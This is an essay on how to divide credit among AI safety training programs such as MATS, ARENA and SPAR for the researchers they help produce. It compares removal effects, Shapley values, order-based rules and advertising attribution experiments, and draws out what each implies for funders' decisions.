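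Programs could test the claim from 80,000 Hours more directly with a sample of their shared alumni. Each program would privately estimate its removal effect for each person, and an outside evaluator would add up the estimates and compare the total with the programs' joint effect. The joint effect is harder to estimate, and a lottery at MATS alone can't measure it, because some applicants who lose attend other fellowships and those who attend none may be weaker candidates. If several fellowships held one lottery for their borderline applicants and asked the losers to wait six months, the evaluator could at least measure the joint effect of those fellowships over that period.

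## Dividing credit by Shapley value

The reading group, bootcamp and fellowship in the first invented example together raise someone's chance of becoming a safety researcher by 0.70, but their removal effects add up to 0.90. For the three programs' credit to add up to 0.70, we need a rule for sharing the bonuses that two programs produce together. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. It credits each program with the average of what it adds across every order in which the programs could be added.

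Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's Shapley value as the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". A coalition is any group of players, and a player's marginal worth is how much the group's result improves when that player joins. Here the players are training programs.

### The formula

The Shapley value of program i is

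φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

- φᵢ is the credit that program i receives.
- n is the number of programs.
- S is a set of programs that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of programs in it.
- v(S) is the value of S, which here means how much attending the programs in S raises the person's chance.
- v(S ∪ {i}) is the value of the same set once i has joined, so the second bracket is what i adds.
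- Σ means working this out for every possible S, including the empty set, and adding up the results.

The exclamation marks denote factorials, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is 1. The first bracket is the share of possible orders in which the programs in S, and no others, come before i.

The empty set must have a value of zero, as *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) specifies. The person in the example has a 0.10 chance without any program, so we subtract 0.10 from every figure. The three programs can join in six orders:

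| Order | Reading group adds | Bootcamp adds | Fellowship adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, B, F | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| G, F, B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B, G, F | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B, F, G | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| F, G, B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| F, B, G | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The averages add up to 0.70. If 100 people like this attend all three programs, the reading group gets credit for 15 researchers, the bootcamp for 15 and the fellowship for 40. The total is 70, the number of researchers the programs added.

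The two similar fellowships can be added in only two orders. Whichever comes first adds 0.60 and the other adds 0.10, so each has a Shapley value of (0.60 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.35. The two values also add up to the joint effect of 0.70.

### The four conditions

Other rules would also produce figures that add up to 0.70. We could give each program a third, for example. The argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) lists:

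1. **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the value of all the programs together.
2. **Symmetry:** two programs that add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal shares.
3. **Null player:** a program that never adds anything gets nothing.
4. **Additivity:** if we divide two outcomes separately and add up each program's shares, we get the same result as dividing the combined outcome.

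Additivity makes the rule practical for a whole cohort, because an evaluator can divide the credit for each alumnus separately and then add up each program's shares.

The example shows why any rule that meets all four conditions must divide credit as the Shapley value does. The joint effect of 0.70 consists of what each program adds alone, plus two bonuses of 0.10, one for combining the fellowship with the reading group and one for combining it with the bootcamp. By the null-player condition, the bootcamp gets none of the first bonus. The reading group and fellowship are equally necessary to that bonus, so symmetry and efficiency give them 0.05 each. The second bonus is split the same way between the fellowship and the bootcamp. Additivity lets us add up the pieces, which gives the reading group 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and the fellowship 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.40.

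The same method works for substitutes, except that the bonus is negative. The two similar fellowships add 0.60 each on their own but only 0.70 together, so they overlap by 0.50. Each loses half of that, which leaves 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35.

### Sempere's case against counterfactuals

Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, argued in *Shapley values* (2019) that people trying to do good should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. In one example, which Sempere credits to Rohin Shah, two donors, Alice and Bob, have $1,000 each. Project P needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R need $1,000 each and produce 10 units each.

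| What they fund | Total good | Each donor's removal effect | Each donor's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fund P | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| One funds Q and the other R | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Funding Q and R does more good, but donors who compare removal effects will prefer P, because each donor can claim all 15 of its units. Donors who compare Shapley values will choose Q and R. Sempere also gives a case in which counterfactual impact is too low. If Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, neither affected whether the world got it, but the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

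The first example depends on both donors still being free to choose. If Bob has already given to P and can't get his money back, Alice can add 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding Q. If she still treated Bob as an equal contributor, she would compare 7.5 with 10, choose Q and do less good. One reader raised this objection in reply to Sempere, and another answered that it misapplies the rule, because Bob's payment is now fixed and Alice is the only player left. That seems right, but a single player's Shapley value is the same as her removal effect. The two methods therefore give different advice only when at least two people's decisions are still open, and someone has to judge whether they are.

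### Who counts as a contributor

The three-program calculation leaves out the researcher, although no program could have produced a researcher without a person to train. If we add the researcher as an indispensable fourth player, every program's share falls by almost half:

| Contributor | Programs only | Researcher included |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | not counted | 0.417 |
| Reading group | 0.15 | 0.083 |
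| Bootcamp | 0.15 | 0.083 |
| Fellowship | 0.40 | 0.217 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The total rises because it now includes the starting chance of 0.10, all of which goes to the researcher. The researcher also gets half of what each program adds alone and a third of each bonus. Both columns are correct. The first divides only what the programs added, which is what someone comparing programs wants to know, while the second divides the whole chance of a career among everyone who was needed for it.

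Many parties can count as necessary to a fellowship, including its mentors, its donors and whoever provides the office. Sempere describes a life saved by four indispensable parties, one of them a donor who gives $5,000. The donor's removal effect is one life, but their Shapley value is a quarter of a life, so the cost per life rises from $5,000 to $20,000. With 100 indispensable parties, the cost per life would be $500,000. If MATS counted mentors, donors and landlords while LASR counted only programs, MATS would look much more expensive even if the two were equally good.

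Employers and rival candidates also affect how credit is divided, because of displacement. Suppose a safety organisation creates a post that any of seven applicants could fill equally well. If the eight players join in random order, the organisation adds all the value unless it joins first, so it gets 7/8 of the credit. Each applicant gets 1/56, or about 1.8%. Sempere uses this example but gives 85.7% and 2.4%, which are the figures for six applicants.

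If one applicant had needed a fellowship to qualify, the fellowship's share would be 1/252, about 0.4%. In an ordinary placement count, the fellowship would get credit for one whole placement if that applicant got the job. The shares differ so much because the other six applicants could have done the work just as well, which a placement count doesn't reflect. Evaluators who use Shapley values should therefore decide whether they are dividing credit for getting a particular person into the field or for getting the work done.

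### When programs merge

A program's share can also change when the same contributors are grouped differently. Suppose a placement requires a fellowship and either of two bootcamps. The fellowship completes the requirement whenever at least one bootcamp comes before it, which happens in four of the six possible orders, so it gets 2/3 of the credit and each bootcamp gets 1/6.

If one organisation takes over both bootcamps and counts them as a single program, there are only two players, and the placement needs both, so each gets 1/2. The bootcamps' combined share rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although their teaching and students have not changed.

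Merging has the opposite effect on complements. If a placement requires all three programs, each gets 1/3 of the credit, so two of them together get 2/3. If those two merge, they count as one of two necessary players and get 1/2.

This matters for Kairos, which runs SPAR, Pathfinder and the Global Challenges Project workshops. If someone needed MATS and either SPAR or a workshop, Kairos would get 1/3 of the credit with its programs counted separately, and 1/2 with them counted together. If the person needed all three, Kairos would get 2/3 counted separately and 1/2 together. Kairos could report whichever grouping gave it more credit without stating anything false.

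How the analyst lists the players can make a large difference. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state government spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. If the analyst counts the government as one player, the charity gets credit for half of the extra people, at $0.40 each. If the analyst counts it as ten bodies that are all necessary, the charity gets credit for only an eleventh, at $2.20 each. The charity still looks better value than the government, but its cost per vaccination is more than five times as high.

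An evaluator could limit the problem by fixing the list of programs before looking at any results, then also publishing the shares under at least one other grouping. A sensible starting point is to count programs as separate players if a funder could support them separately. For example, Kairos's workshops and SPAR would be two players if a donor could fund one without the other.

### The missing outcomes

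No training program appears to have published a Shapley value for its placements. In his response to the assessment of AI Safety Camp, Ryan Kidd said it was often hard to attribute Shapley value to different stages of training. He suggested judging each program by how well it performs its own role.

The main difficulty is the number of outcomes an evaluator has to estimate. An exact calculation needs the value of every combination of programs, and n programs have 2ⁿ combinations, as *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* explains. Three programs have eight combinations, the nine fellowships in Clay's data have 512, and the 17 programs in Thomas-Walters's audit have 131,072.

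Of the 512 combinations, 502 include at least two fellowships, but Clay found only 139 people who had attended more than one. Even if each of them had attended a different combination, 363 of the 502 would have nobody and the rest would have one person each.

A single career requires fewer estimates. If someone attended only SPAR and MATS, we can usually leave out the other programs and estimate four outcomes: with neither program, with SPAR alone, with MATS alone and with both. Each program's Shapley value is halfway between what it adds alone and its removal effect. But we can observe only what happened after the person attended both. The other three outcomes are counterfactuals, and we can't estimate them just by looking at people who attended only SPAR, because those people may have been less committed or less able.

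Analysts often sample random orders instead of working through all of them, as *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* describes. This saves computing time, but they still need the outcomes for the combinations in each sampled order. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) studies a situation closer to that of an evaluator with alumni records, who has results for some combinations and can't choose which. If these aren't the combinations that the standard methods require, reproducing those methods can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of players.

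A more practical approach is to assume that programs interact only in pairs. For nine fellowships, an evaluator would then need 45 figures, nine for the separate effects and 36 for the bonuses or overlaps between pairs. The assumption is true in the three-program example but could easily be false for real careers, and 139 people are still too few to estimate 36 interactions well.

An error in one estimate can also change every program's credit in ways that are hard to anticipate. Suppose an evaluator estimates that someone who attends the reading group and fellowship, but not the bootcamp, has a 0.70 chance of becoming a researcher, when the true figure is 0.60. The bootcamp's Shapley value falls from 0.15 to 0.117, while the other two each gain about 0.017. The bootcamp loses over a fifth of its credit because of a mistake about people who never attended it. The shares still add up to 0.70,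 so checking their sum wouldn't reveal the error.

The data that programs collect now wouldn't fill the gaps. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. When it asked how the program had helped, 32 people mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These answers offer some clues about how programs interact. For example, a second well-known fellowship may add little to a résumé, while technical skill from ARENA might help someone get more out of MATS. But the survey doesn't divide credit between MATS and other programs, and each cohort that MATS reports separately has only 4 to 20 respondents, too few to compare people by which other programs they attended.

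### Credit for redundant programs

Even with perfect data, a positive Shapley value doesn't mean that a program made a difference. The policy that the 100 organisations campaigned for needed only 50 of them, so it would still have passed if any one had stayed out. But in a random order, each organisation has a 1 in 100 chance of coming 50th and completing the group needed, so the Shapley value also gives each of them 1% of the credit.

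The problem is starker with two programs and a certain outcome:

| What the person needed | Removal effect of each program | Shapley value of each program |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs | 1 | 1/2 |
| Either program | 0 | 1/2 |
| Neither program | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the impact points in Open Philanthropy's survey, the Shapley value gives no credit when the person would have succeeded anyway. But two programs can each get half the credit whether closing one would have ended the person's career in AI safety or changed nothing, so a donor who sees only the split can't tell which is true.

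Defenders of the rule reply that zero is also a strange answer when the programs together made all the difference. Sempere gives the example of ten people who each copy an AI model and release it publicly, where the first release does all the damage. Removing any one of them would not have reduced the damage, so nobody would be responsible if we judged them only by their removal effects. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the harm.

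This is a good argument for using Shapley values to assign responsibility after the event. Defenders also argue that organisations will stop contributing if they expect no credit for work that others might have done. If 51 of the 100 campaigns reason this way and withdraw, the policy fails.

But an organisation that cares about its counterfactual impact wouldn't necessarily withdraw, because it has to decide before it knows what the others will do. Suppose each of the other 99 has a 50% chance of campaigning. There is then about an 8% chance that exactly 49 of them campaign, so that one more campaign decides the outcome. The organisation's expected effect is therefore well above its 1% share of the credit. It falls to almost nothing only if the organisation is confident that far more or far fewer than 49 others will campaign, and then its money probably would do more good elsewhere.

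### Why a share doesn't settle what to fund

Rewarding programs by their Shapley value can also create bad incentives. Suppose one fellowship already adds 60 researchers for every 100 people it trains. A second organiser has $2 million, enough for either a similar fellowship for the same people, which would add 10 more researchers, or a course for people no other program reaches, which would add 20. The organiser could still get more credit for the fellowship, because the Shapley value would split the two fellowships' combined total between them.

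| Second organiser's choice | Researchers added by both programs | Second organiser's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Similar fellowship | 70 | 35 |
| New course | 80 | 20 |

An organiser who wanted the most credit would open the second fellowship, and the field would end up with ten fewer researchers than it could have had. Only 10 of the 35 researchers credited to the new fellowship are additional. The other 25 would otherwise be credited to the first fellowship, whose share falls from 60 to 35.

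Sempere claimed, with an informal proof, that if everyone maximised their Shapley value per dollar, total good per dollar would be as high as possible, but this example is an exception. Treating the first fellowship as given would solve the problem, because the second organiser would then compare 10 for another fellowship with 20 for the course. But if both organisers are still deciding and each expects the other to open a fellowship, each can claim 35 by opening one too and only 20 by running the course. Sempere has since become more cautious about the method.

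The defenders' argument about coordination is stronger. Suppose two funders each support one of the similar fellowships, and each calculates a removal effect of 10. Both might withdraw because this looks like poor value, and the field would lose 70 researchers. A Shapley value of 35 would make each more reluctant to withdraw. The same concern applies to funders who make grants every year, since each may change its plans in response to what the others did last time.

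However, funders who can talk to each other don't need to divide the credit to avoid this mistake. The estimates behind the Shapley values already show that one fellowship alone adds 60 researchers and both together add 70, so closing both would lose 70 researchers, while closing just one would lose 10. How much a funder should pay for those 10 depends on what else the money could do. The two shares of 35 would be useful mainly if the funders wanted to publish figures that add up, or had to agree on how to split the cost.

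## Dividing credit by the order of attendance

The Shapley value averages over every order in which someone could attend a set of programs, including orders that nobody followed. In the three-program example, we know that the person attended the reading group, then the bootcamp, then the fellowship. Together, the programs raised their chance of becoming a safety researcher by 0.70, and an evaluator could use the order of attendance to divide the credit for that increase.

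### First, last or step by step

The simplest rules give all the credit to either the first program or the last. Step-by-step credit instead gives each program credit for what it added when the person attended it.

| Rule | Reading group | Bootcamp | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the first program | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| All to the last program | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Step by step | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
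| Shapley value, for comparison | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Every row adds up to 0.70, so none of these rules counts an outcome twice. Reading groups and introductory courses get the most credit under the first-program rule, and fellowships get the most under the last-program rule. The bootcamp gets no credit under either rule because it came in the middle. Among fellowships, ERA would lose more under a last-program rule because its alumni more often go on to another fellowship, while MATS would lose more under a first-program rule because its alumni more often arrive from one.

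The first- and last-program rules are easy to apply because they need only a record of attendance. But if someone's first program was a BlueDot course and they leave it off their public profile, the first-program rule gives all the credit to the next program they attended. The last program is easier to identify, but it can change. Under the last-program rule, MATS would lose all its credit for an alumnus who later joined the Anthropic Fellows Program.

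Step-by-step credit requires estimates of what would have happened, though fewer than the Shapley value does. For three programs, an evaluator estimates the person's chance with no program and then after each program in turn, which takes four estimates instead of eight. Nine programs require ten estimates instead of 512.

This rule favours late programs when programs are complements. The fellowship's 0.50 includes both 0.10 bonuses from combining it with the earlier programs, which get no credit for those bonuses even though they helped to produce them. When programs are substitutes, the rule favours early ones. Of the two similar fellowships in the earlier example, the first would get 0.60 and the second 0.10, even if they differed only in their dates.

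### How an early program works through a later one

In the three-program example, the person is certain to get into the fellowship. In practice, helping someone get in may be the most useful thing an early program does.

Suppose a bootcamp raises someone's chance of admission to a fellowship from 10% to 30%, and the fellowship raises their chance of a research post by 40 percentage points. Even if the bootcamp helps in no other way, it raises the chance of a research post by

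(0.30 − 0.10) × 40 = 8 points.

Out of 100 people like this, the fellowship admits 30, including 20 who got in only because of the bootcamp. The fellowship leads to extra research posts for 40% of the 30, or 12 people, and eight of them are among those 20. The field would have eight fewer researchers without the bootcamp and 12 fewer without the fellowship, so each program can truthfully claim that many. The claims add up to 20, but closing both programs would leave the field with only 12 fewer researchers, because both claims include the same eight people.

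An evaluator can divide the 12 step by step in two ways. The first credits the bootcamp with what it would have achieved if everyone had stopped there, which is nothing, so the fellowship gets all 12. The second credits the bootcamp with how much people's prospects had improved by the end of it, with the fellowship still ahead of them. The bootcamp then gets eight, and the fellowship gets the four it would have added without the bootcamp. Anyone who publishes step-by-step credit should therefore say which method they used.

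Credit also depends on why the bootcamp raises the chance of admission. One possibility is that it improves applicants' skills. Applicants to the empirical track at MATS complete one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical ability, and ARENA might help them do better. They would keep those skills even if MATS rejected them.

Selectors may also treat the bootcamp as a credential. A reviewer who trusts ARENA's admissions process might favour its graduates even if they had learned nothing there. MATS suggests that people who mainly want "an academic credential or resume signal" should reconsider applying, but in its 2025 alumni survey almost as many people mentioned a stronger résumé as greater skill. If a credential only changes which of two equally good applicants gets a place, the bootcamp has helped its graduate without adding a researcher to the field.

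References can help in a similar way, but they may also give selectors new information. MATS asks applicants for two referees, and a SPAR mentor who has supervised an applicant for three months can describe how that person handles a research problem. MATS advises applicants to publish their work partly to "cultivate strong references". Accurate references could add researchers to the field by helping MATS choose people who will gain more from the program.

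Finally, a bootcamp might motivate someone to apply who otherwise wouldn't have. This would increase the number of applications from bootcamp graduates, but not necessarily the share that succeed, so comparing admission rates wouldn't show this effect.

MATS could partly separate these effects by using its own records to compare ARENA graduates with other applicants who had the same assessment scores. If the graduates got more offers, reviewers were probably responding to the credential or the references. MATS doesn't contact referees until later in the process, so what they say can't explain an advantage at the first stage. To isolate the credential's effect, MATS could hide the names of earlier programs from reviewers for a random half of applications.

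### The same problem in advertising

Advertisers have a similar problem when a customer sees several adverts before buying something. They call the purchase, or another action they wanted the customer to take, a conversion. They have run thousands of experiments, so we can check how accurate their rules for dividing credit are.

First-touch attribution gives all the credit to the first advert, and last-touch gives it all to the last. INSEAD Knowledge's *Making Sense of Attribution in Online Advertising* compares last-touch to giving a football goalscorer all the glory and ignoring whoever made the final pass. In an example from Google's *About attribution models*, a customer clicks a restaurant's adverts after four searches, the first for "restaurant tuscany" and the last for the restaurant by name. Last-touch credits only the advert from the final search, although the customer already knew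 about the restaurant by then. Google Ads has withdrawn its first-click rule and three other fixed formulas, but still offers last click.

The choice of rule can also affect what people do. *Beyond the Last Touch* (Berman, 2018) models an advertiser buying space from two publishers. In the model, last-touch attribution led to too many adverts, and at least one of the two alternatives, the Shapley value or no attribution, always earned the advertiser at least as much. A last-program rule could similarly encourage fellowships to admit people who are about to be hired anyway.

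Data-driven attribution bases credit on customers' behaviour instead of a fixed rule. Google's *About data-driven attribution* explains that it compares the paths of customers who convert with those of customers who don't. An advert for New York bike tours gets more credit if people who click it and then a Brooklyn advert buy more often than people who click only the Brooklyn advert. For careers, this would mean comparing people who attended SPAR and MATS with people who attended only MATS. If the first group were more committed to begin with, SPAR would get credit for their commitment.

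Some data-driven systems use a Markov chain, a model of how often customers move from one advert to another or to a purchase. An analyst estimates an advert's removal effect by removing the advert from the model and calculating how far the chance of a purchase falls. However, *A Graphical Point Process Framework for Understanding Removal Effects in Multi-Touch Attribution* (2023) notes that dividing credit this way has little theoretical justification.

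Other systems use Shapley values, which depend on the analyst's inputs. Zhao, Mahboobi and Bagheri (2018), in *Shapley Value Methods for Attribution Modeling in Online Advertising*, used data only from customers who had converted. With that data, their formula simply splits the revenue from each customer equally among the channels the customer had visited. They also developed an "ordered" version, which shows how much of a channel's credit it earned as the first contact, the second and so on, without changing the channel's total.

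For 100 people who attended all three of our example programs, this method would give each program a third of the 80 who became researchers, or about 27. The ordinary Shapley values were 15, 15 and 40. The method doesn't reflect the fellowship's larger effect, and it also credits the programs with the ten people who would have become researchers anyway. Either set of figures could appear in an impact report as Shapley values.

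### What experiments found

*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) checked last-click attribution against 2,226 experiments at Meta that withheld adverts from a random group of users. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming that every campaign had the average effect, last-click attribution scored 0.19. A model trained on the results of other experiments scored 0.88.

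The errors varied by industry. In e-commerce, last-click counted about 1.2 times as many conversions as the adverts had caused, but in travel it counted twice as many. A single correction for all programs could therefore be badly wrong for some.

Last-click did better when used only to judge whether a campaign had passed a set threshold for success. It disagreed with the experiments in 12–20% of campaigns, compared with 8–12% for the trained model. A crude rule can therefore get the size of an effect wrong and still usually lead to the right decision. The American Marketing Association's *Multitouch Attribution in the Customer Purchase Journey* describes a small online firm that allocated its budget better by averaging first- and last-touch credit.

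More data about each person may not be enough to replace experiments. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used 663 Facebook experiments to test two statistical methods for estimating the effect of adverts without the random control groups. Neither method was reliable, even with over 5,000 pieces of information about each user, which is far more than any training program knows about its applicants.

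Amazon combines last-touch attribution with experiments. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which last-touch attribution credits a campaign with 1,000 conversions but an experiment shows that it caused 900. The advertiser can then multiply the last-touch figures for similar campaigns by 0.9. MATS could do the same after an admissions lottery. If a last-program count credited MATS with 80 placements and the lottery showed that it caused 40 of them, it could halve the count for later cohorts.

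That correction might not stay accurate for long. When Gordon and colleagues used campaigns from 2019 to predict effects in 2020, their model's score fell from 0.81 to 0.60. AI safety hiring and the choice of programs have probably changed at least as much from year to year. The model also scored only 0.37 when they trained it on 50 experiments, and AI safety programs are unlikely to hold 50 lotteries soon.

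### A case for step-by-step credit

*A Time To Event Framework For Multi-touch Attribution* (Shender, Amini and colleagues, 2020) describes a system developed at Google that removes adverts one at a time, starting with the last, and credits each with the resulting fall in the estimated rate of conversions. In one example, the first advert doubles a customer's rate from 1 to 2 and the second triples it to 6, so the first gets 1 unit of credit and the second gets 4. Shapley values would give them 2 and 3.

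Shender and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem unfair to the first advert. They reason that an advertiser bidding for the first advert doesn't know whether the customer will see a second, so it makes sense to pay only for what the first adds alone, then pay more for the second if the customer has already seen the first. They think Shapley values may be better for comparing campaigns afterwards.

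The argument is weaker for training programs, because a reading group's funders can often predict what its members will do next. If a third of the members usually go on to a fellowship, a funder can count the expected benefit of combining the two. A funder who ignored that benefit would undervalue the reading group. For a new reading group whose members have no clear next step, step-by-step credit would be a reasonable way to be cautious.

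### Asymmetric Shapley values

An evaluator may know only part of the order in which programs affect each other. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, developed a rule for a similar situation in machine learning, explaining a model's predictions using facts such as a person's age or education. Their rule drops the symmetry condition, so a cause can get more credit than its effect. It keeps the other three conditions, so the shares still add up to the total.

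The credit for program i is

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [ v(i and everything before it in π) − v(everything before i in π) ].

Here π is one possible order, w(π) is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The ordinary Shapley value gives every order the same weight. Frye and colleagues use causal knowledge by giving zero weight to any order that puts a known effect before its cause, and equal weight to the rest.

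Suppose we know that the reading group prepares people for the fellowship, but we don't know where the bootcamp fits. In three of the six possible orders, the reading group comes before the fellowship. If we also knew where the bootcamp fits, only one order would remain, and the result would match step-by-step credit.

| Orders included | Reading group | Bootcamp | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
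| Reading group before fellowship | 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.467 |
| Reading group, bootcamp, fellowship | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The reading group loses credit when we recognise it as a cause, which may seem odd. A cause gained credit in an experiment by Frye and colleagues, who trained a model to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. They required age, sex, race and native country to come before facts such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because the asymmetric value also included credit for its connection with the later facts.

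The difference comes from how we measure what a contributor adds alone. In the census calculation, knowing someone's sex also changes how likely each marital status and occupation is. In our calculation, someone who has attended only the reading group never goes on to a fellowship. If we counted their improved chance of getting into one, as in the second way of dividing the 12 researchers, coming first could increase the reading group's credit. Changing the orders is therefore not enough for an evaluator who wants to reward programs for preparing people for later ones, and they also have to include those prospects.

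### What the order of attendance cannot show

To use asymmetric Shapley values, we need to know what caused what, and we can't learn that from a list of dates. Shender and colleagues point out that people who search for "sneakers" are more likely to buy sneakers, but the search probably didn't make them want sneakers. Someone who attends a reading group and later MATS may likewise have done both because they already wanted a career in AI safety.

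Attendance dates also don't always show when the important decisions happened. ARENA ran its seventh edition from 5 January to 6 February 2026, and the first week was an optional review of neural networks. MATS accepted applications for its summer cohort from 16 December to 18 January. Anyone who went from that ARENA course to the summer cohort must have applied before the course began or during its first two weeks, before ARENA had taught most of its material, so the course could not have given them much of the skill they described in their first application. They could still have listed ARENA as a credential, and the course might have helped with the further evaluations that MATS held from late January to March.

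A later program can also influence whether someone attends an earlier one. For example, someone with an offer from MATS might take a bootcamp to prepare for it. A first-program rule would give the bootcamp all the credit for their career, even though MATS was part of the reason they attended it.

Programs could rule out some of these mistakes by recording when people applied and received offers, as well as when they attended. ARENA could test whether it helps people get into MATS by choosing between borderline applicants by lottery, then comparing how many winners and losers MATS later admits. If ARENA raised the chance of admission from 10% to 30%, as in the invented example, a lottery with about 62 winners and 62 losers who all applied to MATS would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. ARENA's last two reported cohorts had 29 and 26 people, so getting 62 winners would take at least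 three cohorts of that size, even if ARENA filled every place by lottery.

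## Using credit figures in funding decisions

For every 100 people who attend all three programs in the invented example, the fellowship can claim 80 researchers by placement count, 50 by removal effect and 40 by Shapley value. All three figures are correct, but a funder deciding whether to renew the fellowship's grant should use the 50, because the field would lose that many researchers if the fellowship closed and the other programs carried on.

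Other decisions need different figures:

| Decision | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| Close one program while the others continue | Its removal effect |
| Fund or close a whole route into the field | The joint effect of its programs |
| Add a few places to a program | Its effect on applicants near the admission threshold |
| Divide a fixed reward for past results | Shares, such as Shapley values |

### Adding costs to the three-program example

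Suppose the reading group costs $1,000 a person, the bootcamp $10,000 and the fellowship $50,000. The cost per researcher then depends on how we count researchers:

| | Cost per person | Per placement | By removal effect | By Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading group | $1,000 | $1,250 | $5,000 | $6,667 |
| Bootcamp | $10,000 | $12,500 | $50,000 | $66,667 |
| Fellowship | $50,000 | $62,500 | $100,000 | $125,000 |

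Based on its removal effect of 0.50, the fellowship costs $50,000 / 0.50 = $100,000 for each extra researcher. The whole route costs $61,000 a person and has a joint effect of 0.70, so it costs about $87,000 for each extra researcher. Adding up the three removal effects would give 0.90 instead of 0.70 and lower that figure to about $68,000.

Suppose a funder will pay up to $110,000 for an extra researcher. The funder should keep the fellowship, which costs $100,000 per extra researcher by removal effect. If the funder used the Shapley value instead, the fellowship would seem to cost $125,000 per researcher, and the funder would close it. For every 100 people, closing it would save $5 million but lose 50 researchers whom the funder valued at $5.5 million.

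If the funder's limit is $90,000 per extra researcher, funding the whole route is still better than funding nothing, but the fellowship costs too much and should close. Without the fellowship to build on its effect, the bootcamp adds 0.10 to someone's chance instead of 0.20, so its cost per extra researcher doubles to $100,000 and it should close too. That leaves only the reading group, at $10,000 per extra researcher. A funder who closes one program therefore has to recalculate the removal effects of the others.

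Shares are better for setting rewards. Suppose the funder wants to pay programs $20,000 for each researcher they have added. Paying by removal effect would cost $1.8 million for every 100 people, because the three programs' removal effects add up to 90 researchers. Together the programs added only 70, worth $1.4 million at that price. Shapley values would split the $1.4 million into $300,000 each for the reading group and bootcamp and $800,000 for the fellowship.

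### Two organisations that need each other

In the discussion of Joey Savoie's 2018 post on triple counting, one commenter showed how donors can overspend by judging grants separately. In the example, GiveWell spends $6 on charity research and The Life You Can Save spends $6 on promoting it. Together they raise $10, and neither would raise anything without the other. A donor who assumes the research will happen anyway sees $6 of promotion raising $10, which looks worthwhile. If another donor funds the research by the same reasoning, the two spend $12 to raise $10.

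The commenter advised the donor to pay for the promotion if GiveWell would do the research anyway, and to fund neither if GiveWell would drop the research unless someone promoted it. A donor who could pay for both should judge the research and promotion as one $12 project.

A reply pointed out that, if GiveWell does the research only because of the donor, it also matters what GiveWell's $6 would otherwise have done. If it would have done no good, the donor's $6 still gets $10 to good charities. If it would have gone to those charities anyway, they gain only $4. A similar issue arises with mentors' time in training programs. Ryan Kidd says that MATS doesn't pay its mentors, so their work is missing from its budget, but they could have spent those hours on their own research.

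The same problem can arise with three programs. If the programs in our example cost $18,000, $18,000 and $45,000 a person, each would cost $90,000 per extra researcher when measured by removal effect, but the whole route would cost about $116,000 per extra researcher. A funder with a limit of $100,000 would approve all three applications if it assessed them separately, even though it would do better to fund none of them.

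The commenter thought such cases were uncommon, because without GiveWell, The Life You Can Save would promote something else and raise somewhat less than $10. The same is probably true of most training programs, since a fellowship without ARENA graduates to choose from would admit other people. The trap is more likely when a program prepares people for one particular fellowship.

### One funder behind many programs

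Coefficient Giving is like the donor who could pay for both. Asya lists MATS, BlueDot, Constellation, LISA and 80,000 Hours among the biggest grantees of one of its teams, which also funds many university groups. Coefficient Giving also supports Kairos, and *ML4Good — AI Safety Bootcamps* (2025), published under its old name, Open Philanthropy, records a grant of about $140,000. It therefore pays for several steps of many people's careers. It could add up what it spends on a route, count each person once and compare the total cost with the joint effect. A small donor who supports only MATS has to treat the other programs as fixed, so MATS's removal effect is the right figure for them.

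Asya says the team ran its 2020 and 2023 surveys partly to evaluate its own grants and partly to inform Coefficient Giving's view of this kind of work as a whole. A survey that covers every influence serves the second purpose better than separate reports from each program. But Asya doesn't explain how the team treats an outcome that two of its grantees can both claim.

Another Coefficient Giving team has described its method in more detail in *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), which announced 28 grants, worth about $13 million, to organisations that help people into careers in areas such as global health and animal welfare. The most common grants went to career advice and fellowship programs in six countries, including Sweden and Poland. The team judged these programs by how many high-impact career transitions they could achieve for their budget, and compared the result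 with a fixed bar.

That is a reasonable way to judge one program if the transitions would not have happened without it. But if two programs helped the same person, both could pass the bar because of the same transition. The team also estimated an average return of about $5,500 in social benefit per dollar across most of its grants, which would be too high if it counted some benefits twice. Programs in different countries probably overlap little, but there would be much more overlap if the team assessed MATS, SPAR and ARENA this way.

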